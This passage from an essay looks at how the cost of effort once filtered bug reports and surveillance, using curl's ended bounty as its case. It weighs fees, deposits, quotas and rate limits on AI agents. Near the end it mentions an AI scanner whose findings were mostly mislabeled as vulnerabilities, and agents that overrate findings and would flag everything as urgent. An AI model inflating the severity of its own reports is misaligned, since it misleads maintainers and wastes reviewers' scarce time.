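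We can't tell from one project how common such floods are. Figures from HackerOne, the platform that ran curl's bounty, showed little or no increase for comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails in the year before the bounty ended.

### When effort did the protecting

curl needed fewer rules when a report took days to write. Suppose that acceptance is worth B to the sender, in money or reputation, and that writing the report costs c. Sending it pays off if the chance of acceptance is above

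c/B

If acceptance is worth $500 and the report takes $100 worth of work, sending it makes sense only if the chance of acceptance is above 20 per cent. If an agent writes it for 50 cents, a chance above 0.1 per cent is enough, and the maintainer could have to read a thousand reports to find a real one. Without the reward, credit for a discovery might still be worth $20 to the sender, which would justify a 50-cent report if the chance is above 2.5 per cent.

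Nobody designed the old filter, and no rule mentioned it. Legal scholars have described a similar protection against surveillance. When following a suspect took a team of officers, the police could follow only a few people, whatever the law allowed. Suppose a team costs $200 an hour and a police force has $1 million a year to spend. The force can watch one person round the clock for about seven months. With a tracking device that costs $2 an hour, it can watch 57 people round the clock all year for the same money.

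Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, proposed a test for when such a change goes too far. They estimated the hourly cost of the tracking methods in three US Supreme Court cases. They argue that a new method violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of the same surveillance to a tenth or less. The threshold gives courts something to measure, but it is somewhat arbitrary. A court that compared each method only with the one before could approve two successive methods that each cut the cost to a fifth, which would reduce the cost of tracking to a twenty-fifth of the original.

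Rules and design choices can also replace the lost effort. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes systems that their designers deliberately made slow or wasteful. One stock exchange sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable to reduce the fastest traders' advantage. Bitcoin makes computers solve difficult, otherwise useless puzzles before they can add to its record of payments. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) suggests a simpler approach, limiting how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. Like the price of a surveillance team, the limit would make them choose which cases matter most.

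The effort these tasks used to take filtered people unfairly, though. It stopped careless people from writing reports, but it also stopped careful people who had no time. Similarly, the expense of an investigation did little to protect anyone the police especially wanted to follow. Whoever designs a replacement can try to avoid these faults.

### Whom each friction deters

| Friction | Deters | Hardly affects | May unfairly shut out |
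| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fee for each item | People who send many weak items in the hope of a small gain | Rich firms | People with little money or no means of paying abroad |
| Refundable deposit | People who expect rejection | Rich firms and confident senders | People who can't spare the money while they wait |
| Quota on open items | Anyone who sends faster than reviewers can answer | Someone with many accounts | An expert with ten real findings |
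| Delay before sending | People who act on impulse | Agents, which can wait | Anyone with an urgent problem |
| Proof of checking | People who don't understand what they are sending | Agents that can produce the proof | Beginners, and people who find that kind of proof hard to give |

When curl ended its bounty, Stenberg considered charging people to submit reports but decided against it. International payments and disputed charges would have created more work, and the fee would have deterred some people with real findings.

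A refundable deposit reduces the second problem. If the sender loses a deposit D only when the recipient rejects the item, sending pays off when the chance of acceptance is above

(c + D)/(B + D)

With the earlier figures of 50 cents and $500, a $50 deposit raises the threshold from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and a $50 fee raises it to about 10 per cent, so the two deter weak reports almost equally. But a sender whose report has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance loses only $10 on average with the deposit, and $50 with the fee.

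If curl had required a $50 deposit for each of the 45 findings from OSS-Scanner and refunded it only for confirmed vulnerabilities, Anthropic would have lost 40 deposits, or $2,000. Refunding the deposit for any real fault would have reduced the loss to four deposits, or $200. The second condition is fairer because reporters often can't tell whether a bug counts as a vulnerability. The recipient shouldn't keep the lost deposits, since it would then earn money by rejecting reports.

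Anthropic could easily afford either sum, but a student without a spare $50 couldn't submit even one excellent report, however certain the refund. The project could waive the deposit for people who can't afford it, but someone would have to judge those requests, and agents can write them as easily as they write reports. Deposits therefore only partly resolve the objection that friction excludes poor people.

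A quota costs the sender no money. curl's version also adjusts to the speed of the reviewers, because a contributor with two open pull requests can't send a third until someone has dealt with one of them. With 50 contributors, at most 100 pull requests can be waiting, however fast their agents write. A quota of one new item per person per day would let in 50 a day, too many for a reviewer who can handle 10. The main weakness is that one person may open several accounts, so the quota works only as well as the check on who is behind each account.

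A limit tied to past quality could let a reliable contributor have ten items open and a newcomer two. This helps an expert with ten findings and doesn't favour the rich, but inexperienced people are more likely to make mistakes. If each rejection lowered the limit, a couple of bad first attempts could exclude them for good. The limit should therefore never fall to zero, and an honest error, such as calling a real bug a vulnerability, should count less than an invented bug. curl's experience with a limit of two is mildly encouraging. Four weeks after it took effect, Stenberg's weekly email *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* still described a notable number of newcomers. By then more than 200 people had contributed code during the year, though most had presumably joined before the limit.

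None of this does much for people who struggle with the form the proof takes. Someone who can't see well may fail an image puzzle, and someone who can't use a phone may fail a verification call. Under its current policy, curl asks people to explain their findings "briefly and clearly in your own human voice". This is reasonable because AI-written reports can be repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. But a person with dyslexia, or one writing in a second language, may need AI to write clearly. Limiting the opening summary to, say, 200 words would save maintainers much of the reading, and they wouldn't have to ask who or what wrote it.

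Proof of checking also loses its value when agents can supply it. Demonstrating a fault used to take a reporter considerable effort, but Stenberg notes that it now takes a prompt or two. The demonstration still helps the maintainer verify the fault, but it is no longer much evidence that the sender has thought about it. Proof that the fault affects a program people actually use would probably be more informative, and it would exclude many of the contrived combinations of settings that agents try.

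### Limiting the agent instead of the stranger

All these frictions require the recipient to sort strangers, and some honest people will always be turned away. An agent's operator can avoid much of this by limiting what the agent sends. A simple rule is to allow the agent only a few unanswered items with any one recipient. An agent that emails suppliers might have a limit of one, so if a supplier never replies, the agent sends no second email and reports that it got no answer.

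OSS-Scanner could have sent its findings to curl in batches of five, starting with the most serious. Stenberg did something similar by hand, passing the 45 on to the other maintainers over several days to ease the load on them. Curl accepted only five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, so a random batch of five would typically have contained four or five that it didn't accept. After seeing curl's response to that batch, Anthropic could have corrected the labels on the other 40 before anyone at curl had to read them.

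Holding back a dangerous finding leaves users exposed for longer. A severe finding should therefore go out immediately, even if the recipient hasn't responded to the other findings. The operator should have a person confirm the severity first, because an agent that overrates its findings would otherwise send them all as urgent.
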